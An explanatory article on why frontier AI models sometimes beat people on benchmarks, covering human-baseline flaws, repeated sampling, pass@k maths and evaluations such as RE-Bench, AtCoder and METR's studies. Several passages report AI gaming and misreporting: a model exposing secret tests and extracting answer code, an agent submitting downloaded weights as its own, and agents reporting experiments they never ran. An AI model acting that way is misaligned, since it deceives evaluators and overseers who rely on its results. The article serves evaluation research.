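# Why frontier AI models sometimes outperform humans on particular tasks

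## What it means for a model to outperform people

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies build them to answer questions, write, program and carry out tasks on a computer. They score higher than skilled people on a growing number of tests, but they still do worse on much other work, especially long projects whose success is hard to measure. Different researchers attribute this pattern to how evaluators set up the comparison, the computing time used to produce an answer, the material the model learned from, or the model's internal calculations.

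In a hiring exercise at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, a model outperformed people under a time limit but not without one. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes the exercise, in which applicants try to make a program for a simulated computer chip run in as few clock cycles as possible. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since superseded, got the program down to 1,790 cycles in an ordinary session, roughly matching the best human result within the two-hour limit. It reached 1,579 in two hours when Anthropic ran it in a harness, meaning software around a model that in this case let it spend more computation on the problem. After 11.5 hours it reached 1,487 cycles, but the fastest program written by a person with unlimited time was substantially better than anything Claude had produced.

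Newer models have extended their lead in areas where models were already ahead. In July 2026 an OpenAI system competed against twelve of the world's best contestants in the finals of AtCoder, a Japanese programming competition. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that it solved all five problems in the algorithm division and scored 8,300 points, compared with 4,300 for the best human. The system also won the open-ended optimisation division, on a problem the organisers had chosen to help the humans. The previous year's winner, Przemysław Dębiak, guessed in Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) that people would need at least a few more days of work to match its score.

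In one study of scientific research, AI agents fell short of a professional standard. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, for 15 unpublished research directions and the conditions that a good follow-up paper would have to meet. Nine AI agents (models that work through many steps with tools such as a code editor) then wrote a paper on each direction, and an AI judge graded the papers. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an honesty check, most often because they reported work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that didn't match its own records. No scientists wrote papers under the same conditions, so the study has no human score to compare with the agents' results.

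### An uneven profile

It would be natural to conclude that models win short tasks and people win long ones. Some evidence fits: on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, agents outscored experts about four to one with two hours to work and lost two to one with 32, as Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, note. Yet the open-ended AtCoder contest ran over two days and the model won it. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Infrathon*, gave models up to 24 hours to improve software for training and running AI systems. In one task Claude Opus 5.5 had to compress the working memory that a video-generating model keeps. The existing human design shrank that memory 6.82 times on average, the model's design 19.86 times, and the video quality improved as well. (The designers of the human version were not racing anyone, so this is a win over their published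 product and no evidence of what they could do in another 24 hours.)

The long tasks on which models outperform people all have a numerical score that a computer can calculate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by how long the tasks a model can complete would take a person. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that METR's November 2026 update put recent models at about a working week, but that they still fell short of people on work that calls for judgement. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that agents' performance drops substantially when people, rather than an algorithm, assess the work as a whole.

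A six-day trial shows in more detail what the algorithmic score leaves out. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 started from the same point as two human teams preparing conference papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that it reviewed the literature, repaired its computing environment, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents, with human help only on logistics. Experts rejected both of the agent's papers. One complained of a "proof by example" fallacy, another of writing so hedged that it hid what the agent had done. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) concludes that the agent did substantial engineering but made no substantive progress on either problem.

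Models also perform unevenly on tasks that look similar. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures in which agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that serves a finished model. Outside software, Margondai and colleagues write that people keep an advantage in solving unfamiliar problems, knowing when they are wrong, acting physically, and learning from little data. A child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while developers train language models on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. Several of these advantages are shrinking. On GAIA, a set of questions that people find conceptually simple, people scored 92% in 2023 and GPT-4 with plug-ins scored 15%, but later agents have scored substantially higher than GPT-4 did.

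### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run the model on an enormous amount of text. The model predicts each next word or word fragment, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next one more probable. In much of this text, people explain, argue, calculate and write programs, so a model that continues it well can often answer a question or write working code.

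Developers then train the model further, first on example answers by paid writers, which is still imitation, and then by rewarding it for answers that people rate highly (Cunningham, 2023, *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*). Training on ratings differs from imitation because people can often recognise a good text that they could not have written.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the human rating with an automatic check. The model gets a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a programming task with a set of tests. It writes several solutions, usually with a chain of thought (reasoning text that comes before the answer). A program checks each one, and the training process shifts the weights to make whatever led to the accepted solutions more likely. Nobody has to show the model a correct solution. Cunningham makes the same point about programs that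 learned chess or Go by playing against themselves. The result of each game was directly available to them, so human play did not limit how well they could play.

This kind of training needs tasks whose results can be checked easily and reliably, and evaluators can also most easily show a model ahead of people on those tasks. Newman (2025) writes in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* that things that are easier to measure tend to be easier to automate. This overlap may partly explain the models' uneven performance, but it also makes it hard to tell how much of the human lead on other tasks comes from real weakness in the models and how much from a lack of training.

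### Attempts and what a score counts

An attempt, or sample, is one complete answer or run that a model produces. Models pick each piece of text partly at random, so two attempts at the same task usually differ, and one may succeed where the other fails. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts it is based on.

The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the rest, then

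pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a pass@20 of about 64% and a pass@100 of over 99%. The same average success rate across many problems can give a much lower pass@100. Suppose a model solves half the problems in a test 10% of the time and the other half never. Its average success on one attempt is again 5%, but its pass@100 is only about 50%, because more attempts don't help on problems it has no chance of solving.

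Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, even if the model could not have identified which one. Best-of-k scores only the attempt that some check selects as the best of the k, which is closer to what a user can obtain. A verifier is anything that can distinguish good attempts from bad ones, such as a test suite, a proof checker, or a stopwatch for timing a program. With a perfect verifier, one success in a thousand attempts is enough, but if the selection is random, making a thousand attempts gives no better result on average than making one.

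Selection can also happen within what counts as a single attempt. In a run on Hu and colleagues' tasks, an agent may submit many versions, getting a score from hidden tests after each one, and the reported result is the best valid score of the run. Claude's compression design was still improving between its 16th and 22nd submissions. The tests alone were not enough to verify the work. In an early submission, the model had downloaded the weights of the human design from the internet and submitted them as its own, and a separate check on rule-following rejected them.

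### Four grades of outperforming people

"Better than people" can mean better than the average person or better than anyone, and the gap between the two is often large. Cunningham distinguishes four grades for questions with numerical answers, where error is the average squared difference between the answers and the truth across all the questions.

Three people answer two questions, and the correct answer to each is 100. Person A answers 100 and 106, person B answers 106 and 100, and person C answers 112 to both. A's error is the average of 0² and 6², which is 18. B's error is also 18, and C's is 144. In the formulas below, a is the correct answer, m the model's answer, hᵢ the answer of person i, and E the average over questions.

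| Grade | The model's error, E[(a − m)²], must not exceed | Formula | Limit in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | the average of the people's errors | meanᵢ E[(a − hᵢ)²] | 60 |
| Medium | the error of the people's averaged answer | E[(a − meanᵢ hᵢ)²] | 36 |
| Strong | the error of the best single person | minᵢ E[(a − hᵢ)²] | 18 |
| Super-strong | the error left after taking the best person on each question | E[minᵢ (a − hᵢ)²] | 0 |

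A model that answers 107 to both questions has an error of 49 and is superhuman only in the weak sense. A model that answers 104 to both has an error of 16 and beats all three people overall. It is still not superhuman in the super-strong sense, because on each question at least one person knew the exact answer.

The weak grade is always the easiest to pass, and the super-strong grade is always at least as hard as the strong one. Only the medium grade has no fixed place, because, as Cunningham notes, it cannot be ranked against the strong grade. Without person C, the averaged answer in the example becomes 103 on both questions, with an error of 9, so matching the group's average is now harder than matching its best member. The averaged answer can even be better than every individual answer. If the correct answer is 100 and two people answer 90 and 110, their mean is exactly right.

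Published results fall at different points on this scale. Experts in the relevant fields scored 65% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, so a model that scores 70% has passed the weak grade among specialists. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the strong grade on Anthropic's exercise under the two-hour limit, though the person it matched had relied heavily on an earlier Claude model. The AtCoder system met even the super-strong grade when judged by problems solved, since no finalist solved a problem that it missed.

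*When AI Designs AI* (2026) used the best human result on each task as its standard, and AI-designed methods reached it in 10 of 72 configurations, all on three of the six tasks. Whether a model outperforms people can depend entirely on which person it is compared with. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), two people who could use an AI assistant did the same building tasks as an agent. The agent trailed the stronger of the two on most tasks, but overall neither side was consistently ahead.

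The grades don't specify which people a model is compared with. Newman would call an exam result "superhuman" only if nobody on earth could do better even after careful preparation, which is a much higher bar than beating a dozen finalists on the day. On some tasks, no model can reach the highest grade, by definition. For example, a sentence means what competent readers take it to mean, so a model can be more consistent than the average reader but, as Cunningham argues, can hardly be right where all readers are wrong.

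### Three questions an explanation may answer

Someone who asks how a model outperformed a stated group of people may be asking about effort, origin or mechanism. Effort is how many attempts, how much time and how much money went into the result. Origin is the data or practice that gave the model the ability. Mechanism is the computation inside the model that turned this particular problem into this answer.

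A model may get a result both because it tried a thousand times and because it had read the answer in training. For instance, it may have stored a solution so weakly that the solution appears only once in a thousand attempts. Hume found a milder case while looking for a replacement exercise. Claude Opus 4.5 at first missed the best solution to a problem about rearranging data on a chip, then found it when given a longer thinking budget. Engineers on many kinds of hardware have struggled with that problem, and Hume concluded that the model had plenty of training data to draw on. The extra thinking and the training data may both have been necessary, but they don't show what the model computed.

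There are five possible explanations for a model outperforming people on a task. The comparison may favour the model because of which people were chosen, the time and tools they had, or how evaluators scored the work. The model may work faster and make repeated attempts, covering more possibilities in the time available than a person can. It may have memorised the answers, or stored a wider range of knowledge than any individual has. It may have learned from many people, and from practice that was checked automatically, and so become better than any one of those people. It may carry out computations that nobody has yet described.

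## When the comparison favours the model

A claim that a model outperforms people compares two scores. Anything that lowers the people's score, or raises the model's for reasons unrelated to its ability at the task, makes the model look better without improving it. This has happened on some of the best-known tests, and several reported wins shrink or disappear when it is corrected. On the sceptical view, the way the comparison was made is therefore enough to explain many wins, without reference to how the model works.

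### Weak human baselines

Developers work hard to get a high score out of a model, but the people it is compared with may have little reason to try. Human scores may also be based on fewer questions. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined how researchers had obtained the human scores on SuperGLUE, a set of ten English-language tests. The best systems of the time outscored people on six of the ten, but the systems had answered every question, while on almost all the tests people had answered only a sample. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, people scored 89.0% on a sample of 100 questions, about 3% of the set, and a leading system scored 92.4% on the whole set. With only 100 questions, chance alone can move a score of 89% by about six points either way, so it could account for the system's 3.4-point lead.

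Many of the people in these comparisons were crowdworkers, who are paid to do small online tasks. On ReCoRD, a reading test, they earned an average of $3.60 an hour. On the first version of SQuAD, another reading test, they were advised to answer five questions in two minutes. On MultiRC, where each answer is true or false, people got 18.2% wrong, and their pay is unknown. Declerck and colleagues suggest that poor pay lowered these scores. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying the pay.

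The human scores also measured different things. On most of the SuperGLUE tests, researchers took a majority vote of several workers, so a system had to beat the group's joint answer. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, they averaged individual scores, which usually gives a lower score to beat. Declerck and colleagues concluded that claims of superhuman language understanding had no sound basis, and that the same flaws made it impossible to claim that people were still better.

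Experts can be at a disadvantage too. Margondai and colleagues discuss a comparison in which an AI system diagnosed 80 to 85.5% of 304 published medical cases correctly, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The cases were unusually hard, and the physicians were generalists who were not allowed to use a search engine or ask a colleague. The researchers also had ties to Microsoft, whose system they were testing. The gap is large enough that the AI may well still lead under fairer conditions, but the study does not show by how much.

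Even a careful human baseline can be scored in more than one way. The experts who took GPQA, the graduate-level science test, scored 65%, or 74% if the mistakes they later recognised are discounted. A model that scores 70% outperforms them only by the first measure. The time limit can also decide who comes out ahead, as it did on RE-Bench.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for US lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the claim still shows how much a comparison depends on which people the model is compared with. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) first accepted the reported score of 298 out of 400 and examined which test takers it beat.

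The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles. Martínez found that a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile in a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois. But most people who sit the exam in February have failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. On the chart for a July exam, GPT-4 was at about the 68th percentile.

Martínez then estimated the scores of first-time candidates alone, assuming that they follow a normal distribution with a mean of 287.6. About 62% of them would score below GPT-4. The most common pass mark is 270, and about 31% would fall below that. Among those who pass, the share that GPT-4 beats is therefore

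(62 − 31) / (100 − 31) ≈ 45%.

(The paper's abstract gives 48%.) The essays fell furthest:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows depend on Martínez's statistical assumptions, but the drop from February to July comes straight from the Illinois charts. The researchers who ran the original simulation reject the conclusion that the percentile was overstated, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*

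Martínez also checked the score itself. GPT-4 answered 75.6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly in the repeat runs, nearly matching the original 75.7%. The essay score is less certain. The original graders were lawyers without training in bar exam grading, they reported no formal rubric, and at first they knew they were marking a model's work. They compared its essays with sample answers from Maryland whose marks are unknown.

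### Errors in the answer key

On many tests, the correct answer is whatever the test's creators wrote down. Declerck and colleagues found a SuperGLUE passage which explains that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the official answer is that washing your hair with it is bad. Another question asks what affects an object's change in motion, and "Mass of the object" is marked correct while "The object's mass" is marked wrong.

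A person who reads carefully loses points on questions where the answer key is wrong. Margondai and colleagues note that MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions, has errors in the answers to 6.5% of its questions. Someone who knew every correct answer could therefore score as low as 93.5%, and a model that scored 95% would appear to be ahead.

A model can get past this limit if it has learned the habits of the people who wrote the answers. Some tests require a system to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first. Researchers found that some systems did surprisingly well without seeing the first sentence. Crowdworkers writing a contradiction had often just added a negative word, so a system could guess the answer from that word alone. When other researchers built test questions on which such cues no longer worked, the accuracy of BERT, a leading system of the time,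 fell to chance or below.

### Code that passes its tests

Programming benchmarks avoid some of these problems by running the model's code. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and a model solves one when its patch (a proposed change to the code) passes the project's tests. Contamination, where the model has already seen the solution, is a separate problem with this benchmark. Even without contamination, the project might still reject a patch that passes the tests.

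In March 2026 METR published a study in which four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 AI-written patches. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's twelve projects. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's problems and were written by five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

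METR also gave the maintainers 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, so METR scaled the scores to count a 68% approval rate as 100%. A model with a 34% approval rate would therefore score 50%. Even after that adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the automatic tests. The models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

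Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the problem. The maintainers would normally require tests, but METR told them to ignore missing ones, so the review was lenient in that respect.

Even so, METR does not claim the models were incapable of better work. The models had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after comments, and METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the faults. All five models are now out of date. The study shows that a test score overstated how much usable work these models produced, which matters when comparing such a score with a human programmer's.

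METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, an earlier and smaller study, had similar results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time, but none of the 15 patches that METR reviewed by hand was ready to use. Four of those patches had passed the tests, and METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair each one. The tasks had taken the original developers an average of 1.3 hours.

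Human reviewers are also an imperfect standard, as the 68% shows. On GDPval, OpenAI's set of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations, experienced professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. They rated the best 2025 model's work as good as or better than the expert's on just under half of the tasks, but Margondai and colleagues point out that agreement among the graders was limited.

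### Cheating and the time horizon

A model can also pass a test without doing the task. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same set-up. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In some submissions, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code that revealed the secret tests. In another task, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

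METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. (It does not measure how long the model itself can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.) The result depended almost entirely on what METR did with the cheating attempts:

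| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none stated |

The same runs give the model a time horizon of either a long working day or almost seven working weeks. METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths and finding where the success rate falls to 50%. If cheating counts as success, the model passes so many of the long tasks that the 50% point lies far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. If METR excludes the cheating attempts, several of the most informative long tasks have no data left, and the interval around the estimate becomes enormous.

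None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may be too harsh. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do, even if finding the loophole took skill. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, and it considers none of the three figures robust. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

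OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

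### Wins under fair conditions

The sceptical case does not explain every win by a model. Poor test conditions can lower a model's score as well as raise it. When Martínez gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice bar questions with almost no instructions, it got 70.9% right. With detailed instructions and worked examples it got 79.5%, which moved it from the 48th percentile to the 82nd among people who had passed. Correcting only the errors that favour the model therefore biases the comparison too.

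Some results also come from contests with motivated opponents, new problems and outside judges. At the 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, a competition for university teams, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11. According to OpenAI's account in The Decoder, the system received the problems in the same PDF format as the students and had the same five hours. An official judge evaluated its programs in parallel with the students'.

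OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad said that the company's system got 11 of the 12 problems right on its first submission and solved the hardest on its ninth (quoted in Willison, 2025). Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10, which would have placed it second among the university teams, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

This result is hard to blame on weak opponents or a faulty answer key. It is still open to doubt because most of the information about the conditions comes from OpenAI. Its entry was also a group of models, including GPT-5 and an experimental one, and a five-hour limit does not restrict how much computing power a company uses.

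The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, is a second case. In 2024, two Google systems scored 28 of 42 points there, a silver-medal standard, but experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems then had days of computing time. Although a proof checker can rule out wrong proofs, the systems still had more time than the students.

A year later, Gemini Deep Think worked from the ordinary text of new problems, kept to the students' time limit and scored 35 out of 42. The score was officially certified as gold-medal standard, and Margondai and colleagues give it more weight than results that companies announce for their own models. The score puts the system among the best contestants, though not necessarily ahead of all of them.

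The AtCoder win is an even stronger comparison because the opponents were among the world's best. These contests cannot show how the same systems compare with people on work that has no clear right answer, such as writing code that someone will have to maintain for years.

### What to ask of a claimed win

Several groups have proposed better rules for human baselines. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of what models can do in chemistry and biology. Under it, developers report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and any differences between their test and the model's. Developers with no human baseline explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025, written before the standard came out, with its recommendations.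 Many of the recommended details appeared inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports.

Researchers agree less on which people to test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, with the same instructions, answer format and tools as the model. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, instead recruited 24 researchers with experience in the field of their task and paid each of them to read up on the subject for 4 to 16 hours first. At least two experts then attempted each task with the same time, computing power and AI coding assistant as the models, and the better attempt became the baseline. A representative sample suits claims about people in general, but a claim that a model outperforms experts needs a baseline like the one in *TasteVal*.

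Before accepting a claimed win, a reader should ask for the following:

- The number of people, their expertise, their pay or other reason to try hard, and whether the human score is an average, a joint answer or the best result.
- The same questions, instructions and tools for both sides, with a reason for every difference. If the work is open-ended, there should be results at more than one time limit.
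- The number of attempts and the amount of computing power behind the model's score, and how the developers chose the attempt that they reported.
- The margin of error on both scores, especially if the people answered only a sample of the questions.
- An estimate of how many official answers are wrong, and evidence that the model had not seen the questions before.
- A blind review by experts of some of the work that passed the automatic check, mixed with human work so that the reviewers' own strictness is visible.
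- A description of how the evaluators looked for cheating, and the score under each way of counting it.
- The name of whoever ran the test, and whether the model's developer could veto what they published.

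## Speed and repeated attempts

An AI agent can make more attempts at a task than a person can in the same amount of time. Applicants in Anthropic's two-hour hiring exercise typically spent half the time reading and understanding the problem, according to Hume, while an AI agent can start writing, running and discarding programs within minutes. A model may therefore outperform a skilled person even if it is worse on any single attempt, provided it makes many more attempts and there is a way to identify the good ones.

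### How a weaker competitor can win

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts therefore has about an 86.7% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. When p is small, a 90% chance of at least one success takes roughly 2.3/p attempts, which is about 115 when p is 2% and 2.3 million when p is one in a million.

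If a model instead succeeds 4% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half, its average success rate is still 2%, but with 100 attempts at each task, it solves only 49.2% of all the tasks.

The table below compares these two invented models, each making 50 attempts an hour, with a person who makes one attempt an hour and succeeds 20% of the time on every task.

| Time allowed | Person | Model with 2% on every task | Model with 4% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest |
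|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 36% | 86.7% | 49.2% |
| 8 hours | 83.2% | over 99.9% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 50% |

The person is ten times as likely to succeed on each attempt, yet both models win at two hours. By eight hours the person has overtaken the uneven model, which has already solved nearly everything it ever will. (Real people also learn from their failed attempts, so their chances improve as the day goes on.)

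Many tasks have no simple pass or fail, only better and worse results. Suppose two workers' results follow normal distributions with the same spread, and one worker is a standard deviation worse on average. The best of ten results from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above its mean. The weaker worker's best of ten is therefore

−1 + 1.54 = 0.54

standard deviations better than the stronger worker's average attempt. Four tries are enough to draw level. A larger gap takes far more: between 25 and 30 tries for two standard deviations, and between 400 and 500 for three. If the stronger worker also gets ten tries, the original gap returns in full.

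Workers whose results vary the most gain the most from repeated attempts. If results are normally distributed and a weaker worker averages one standard deviation below a stronger one, the weaker worker's best of ten attempts will be, on average, 0.54 standard deviations above the stronger worker's average when their results vary equally. If the weaker worker's results vary twice as much, that lead grows to 2.08 of the stronger worker's standard deviations.

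### Repeated sampling in practice

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Large Language Monkeys*, using models that are long out of date. They took up to 10,000 answers per problem on four tests of mathematics and programming, and 250 per problem on a fifth test, SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real software faults. The models had no information about earlier attempts when they made each new one.

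GPT-4o beat three weaker models on every test where they were compared with one attempt per problem, but all three passed its single-attempt score when given enough attempts. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the SWE-bench Lite problems with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result at the time was 43%, from a system that combined GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

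The weaker model was also cheaper to run. With the same agent software, five attempts by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the problems for $10.80 in total, while one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. With the same amount of computation, the smaller of two Llama 3 models could make more attempts and solved more problems on three of the tests, but the larger one almost always did better on programming-contest problems.

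Brown and colleagues did not calculate pass@k from an average success rate. For each problem they generated N answers, counted the c correct ones, and worked out how many of the possible sets of k answers would contain at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − (N − c choose k) / (N choose k).

If two of a model's 100 answers to a problem are correct, its pass@10, the chance that 10 answers drawn at random from the 100 include a correct one, is 1 − (90 × 89)/(100 × 99), or about 19.1%. The overall score was the average across problems, and problems the model never solved counted as zero.

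The share of problems solved often rose by a similar amount each time the number of attempts grew tenfold. One would expect this if problems differ widely in difficulty, because the first attempts solve the easy ones and each further gain has to come from problems that a single attempt is less likely to solve.

### RE-Bench

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested people and AI agents under the same conditions for different lengths of time. It has seven research-engineering tasks, such as speeding up a small program for a graphics processor. Each competitor got a working solution to start from, a machine with one to six powerful graphics processors, and a way to score progress. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, of which 82% scored above zero and 24% matched or beat a strong reference solution.

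The agents ran on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both since superseded. They scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours per task. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high. These totals could be split across several attempts, with only the best one counting. The human score at 32 hours was the best result from four experts, so people benefited from repeated attempts too.

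Wijk and colleagues found that agents submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as people. Most of those solutions scored close to zero, but a few were excellent. Results this uneven benefit most from a best-of-k score, which counts only the best of k attempts. On the graphics-processor task, both models found solutions that beat those of all nine experts who tried it.

The agents' speed is a good explanation for their lead at two hours, when people had barely started. The agents did not stay ahead, perhaps because further attempts mostly repeated what they could already do, as with the uneven model in the table. The tasks also had clearer goals and quicker feedback than most real research engineering, which favours anyone who can submit often.

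Newer models score much higher on RE-Bench. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports an average score of 1.27 for that model, on a scale adjusted to human performance, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. On one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. The model card doesn't give the time limit or the number of attempts, so these results can't be added to the comparison at 2, 8 and 32 hours.

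Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* lists the share of runs in METR's public logs that counted as successes: 1.2% for o1-preview, 38% for GPT-5, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. The lab doesn't specify how good a solution had to be to count. At these rates, o1-preview would need about 60 runs for an even chance of succeeding at least once, while Claude Opus 4.6 would nearly always succeed on the first. Repeated runs can therefore explain little of a newer model's success on these tasks, although an agent can still test many versions within a single run.

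### Speed without starting over

A fast model can also use its speed to read more. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with people at reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled form alone. On two small programs, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 understood the code about as well as the best group of human analysts. The results ruled out these models being more than one point worse on a seven-point scale. Each model's score was its average over five runs, so a single lucky run could not produce the result.

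People followed the structure of the program and kept returning to parts they had already read. The strongest agents fetched code from all over the program and rarely looked at the same part twice. They could do this because everything they fetched stayed in the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can work with at once. Doria and colleagues checked whether 4,000 real programs would fit in a window of a million tokens (words or word fragments). Depending on the kind of program, between 1.9% and 39.1% were too large, even when decompiled into a readable form. On those programs, an agent would have to choose what to read, as people do.

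### Anthropic's take-home test

More than 1,000 applicants took Anthropic's hiring exercise in the year and a half after it began in early 2024. Hume estimates that by May 2025 over half of them would have done better to hand the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all applicants within the four-hour limit, so Hume made the exercise harder and shortened it to two hours. The results on this version, where fewer clock cycles are better, show how far extra computation can take a model:

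| Model | Conditions | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | many hours in Anthropic's harness | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ordinary session | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 hours in the harness | 1,579 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | many more than 2 hours in the harness | 1,548 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours in the harness | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | many hours in an improved harness | 1,363 |

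Extra working time made up for a small difference between models but not for a large one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older and cheaper model than Claude Opus 4.5, beat the newer model's two-hour result by working for much longer. Claude Opus 4 also worked for many hours, but its result was still far behind what Claude Opus 4.5 achieved in an ordinary session.

How the model used the time also mattered. Claude Opus 4.5 saved 92 cycles between two hours and 11.5 hours, and another 124 after Anthropic improved the harness. In the ordinary session, the model passed Anthropic's hiring threshold in under an hour, then stopped because it concluded that the chip's memory speed made further progress impossible. Most people reach the same conclusion. When Hume told the model what cycle count was achievable, without explaining how to reach it, the model found the trick it had missed after some more reasoning.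 It evidently could have found the trick earlier if it had kept looking.

### Building on partial successes

A model that starts each attempt from scratch loses the progress made in failed ones. Suppose a strong program needs five separate improvements, and a model finds any given one in a tenth of its attempts. The chance of finding all five in a single attempt is one in 100,000. If the model can keep each improvement and build on it, it needs an average of ten attempts per improvement, or 50 in total.

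Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works in this second way. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) describes how the system keeps a population of programs and prompts language models to propose changes to them. AlphaEvolve then runs the new programs, scores them, and uses the best as starting points for the next round. The models' weights stay fixed throughout, so any progress on the problem comes from the search and the models' existing abilities.

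The Zarankiewicz problem suits repeated attempts. Mathematicians look for a grid of zeros and ones that contains as many ones as possible while avoiding certain patterns. Finding a better grid is hard, but a computer can quickly count the ones in a proposed grid and check it for forbidden patterns.

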